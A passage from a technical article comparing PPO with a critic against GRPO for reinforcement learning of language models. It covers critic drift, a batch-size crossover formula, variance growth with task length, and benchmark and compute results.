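The accuracy tests don't establish whether the frozen critic stays accurate as the policy changes, because they varied only the prompts. With Llama 3 8B, the frozen critic ranked the better of two answers higher 68.1 percent of the time on held-out data from the same source, against 60.6 percent for PPO's critic. On prompts from a different dataset, the figures were 63.3 and 57.5 percent. A direct test would save the policy at several points in training, have each saved copy finish the same partial answers many times, and compare the average rewards with the frozen critic's predictions.

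Drift may have been small in these experiments, because a KL penalty kept the policy near its starting point and the runs were short. With the 8-billion-parameter base model, reward peaked after about 800 steps. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed critic may fail when conditions change a lot, and suggest refreshing it periodically with new preference data. Each refresh would bring back some of the movement in the critic's estimates that freezing removes.

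### Why batch size affects the choice

Whether a critic is worth keeping depends partly on how many responses go into each policy update. In the November 2026 study described earlier, Wei and colleagues also compared PPO with GRPO. They varied batch size, bootstrapping and task length across more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of which used language models.

In the earlier formula, the expected cosine between the estimated and true gradients is about $c/\sqrt{1+\nu/B}$, where $c$ is the alignment of the average estimated gradient with the true one, $\nu$ is the noise scale and $B$ is the batch size. A larger batch shrinks $\nu/B$ but leaves $c$ unchanged, so if critic errors turn the average gradient away from the true one, sampling more responses reduces the noise without correcting the direction.

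PPO can therefore lead at small batch sizes, where its lower noise matters most, and fall behind at large ones. Setting the two expected cosines equal gives the batch size where they cross:

$$B^* = \frac{\nu_{\text{GRPO}} - k\,\nu_{\text{PPO}}}{k - 1}, \qquad k = \Big(\frac{c_{\text{GRPO}}}{c_{\text{PPO}}}\Big)^2 .$$

In the earlier invented example, bootstrapping reduced $\nu$ from 4,000 to 1,000 and $c$ from 1 to 0.9, which puts the crossing at about 11,800 responses. Lighter bootstrapping might give $\nu = 2{,}000$ and $c = 0.99$, which would move the crossing to about 96,500 responses.

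Longer tasks can move it too. Without a baseline, the gradient estimate from one response is

$$R \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t).$$

Each term in the sum averages zero given the preceding tokens, so the products of different terms also average zero. The expected squared length of the sum therefore equals the sum of the terms' expected squared lengths. If each of these is at most $C$ and the reward lies between 0 and 1, the variance is at most $CT$. This bound allows the variance to grow in proportion to the number of tokens, $T$, but doesn't prove that it will. If both methods' noise scales doubled, the crossing would move to twice the batch size.

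### What the training runs found

| Setting | Policy | Task length | Responses per update | Training seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two simulated control tasks | Small network | 5, 25 or 200 actions | 4 to 65,536 | 5 |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-3B | Up to 4,096 tokens | 4 to 4,096 | 3 |
| Terminal tasks | Qwen3.5-4B | Up to 65,536 tokens and 64 turns | 128 to 2,048 | 1 |

Both methods used the same policy loss and started from the same policy. PPO used the length-adaptive rule for $\lambda_\pi$, with α between 0.1 (heavy bootstrapping) and 1.5 (light). Because $\lambda_V$ was always 1, these runs test bootstrapping in the policy's advantages, not in the value targets.

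The table compares GRPO with the best PPO variant at each batch size. Scores are average percentages on five mathematics benchmarks and two terminal benchmarks.

| Task | Responses per update | GRPO | Best PPO | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 43.0 | +2.7 |
| Mathematics | 16 | 43.3 | 45.2 | +1.9 |
| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | +1.0 |
| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5 | 47.3 | +0.8 |
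| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3 | 48.1 | −0.2 |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 48.2 | +0.1 |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | 33.8 | +4.7 |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | 38.8 | +5.9 |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | 39.1 | +0.2 |

Choosing the best PPO variant after seeing the results slightly overstates PPO's performance, but all three variants scored higher than GRPO in mathematics at batch sizes of 4 and 16. At 1,024 and 4,096, GRPO tied with the lightly bootstrapped variants and beat the heavily bootstrapped one by 1 to 2 points.

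Part of PPO's lead at the smallest batch may come from GRPO having so few answers to compare. With four responses in the batch, GRPO compared two answers to each of two problems. If the policy solves a problem half the time, half of such pairs have equal rewards and contribute nothing.

The control tasks show the effect of episode length more clearly, because Wei and colleagues could vary it separately. In Pendulum, where the policy swings up a pole and balances it, GRPO led heavily bootstrapped PPO at every batch size when episodes had 5 actions. GRPO needed 256 episodes per update to take the lead when episodes had 25 actions, and 65,536 when they had 200. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, lightly bootstrapped PPO was still ahead of GRPO at the largest batch size when episodes had 200 actions.

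Wei and colleagues also measured the gradients in these tasks, using about two million episodes to estimate each true gradient. As episodes grew from 5 to 200 actions, GRPO's noise scale rose from 13 to 533 in Pendulum and from 144 to 4,032 in HalfCheetah. In HalfCheetah, PPO's alignment was always lower than GRPO's, and its noise scale was lower in 66 of 90 comparisons. Heavily bootstrapped PPO lost more alignment as training went on. A critic that lagged behind its policy could cause this, but the measurements don't identify the cause.

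### When a critic saves computation

A critic adds computation to every update, but it can save much more if it allows smaller batches. In the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 responses per update scored 33.8 percent and used an estimated 91 GPU-hours, while GRPO with 512 responses scored 32.9 percent and used 342. The PPO estimate excludes about 50 GPU-hours of critic pretraining, which all the PPO runs shared. For someone training a single model, that pretraining would raise PPO's total to about 141 GPU-hours, still well under half of GRPO's.

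Generating responses accounted for about 80 percent of GRPO's computation in these tasks, which is why needing fewer of them saved so much. At 2,048 responses per update, the two methods scored about the same and GRPO used 18 to 29 percent less computation. A critic is therefore most useful when responses are long and take a lot of computation to generate, and the developer can generate only a few hundred per update. T1's comparison with GRPO, described earlier, also favoured PPO on terminal tasks.

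The terminal results come from one training run per setting. Wei and colleagues repeated the evaluations eight times, but this doesn't show how much the scores would vary between training runs. They used only one starting model for each kind of language task, and every run in a setting had the same number of updates, so larger batches also meant more training data. PPO's critic was given reference solutions or hidden tests, which many developers don't have, though these made little difference in mathematics.

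Every language-model run used verifiable rewards. In ordinary RLHF, chat answers are usually much shorter than terminal sessions, which should reduce gradient noise and help GRPO or RLOO catch up at smaller batch sizes. The good results for RLOO in *Back to Basics* fit this expectation. But preference scores also make dividing by the group's standard deviation a problem. In Pendulum with 25 actions, where rewards were also continuous, group standard deviations came to differ by a factor of several hundred, and GRPO did worse with the division than without it.
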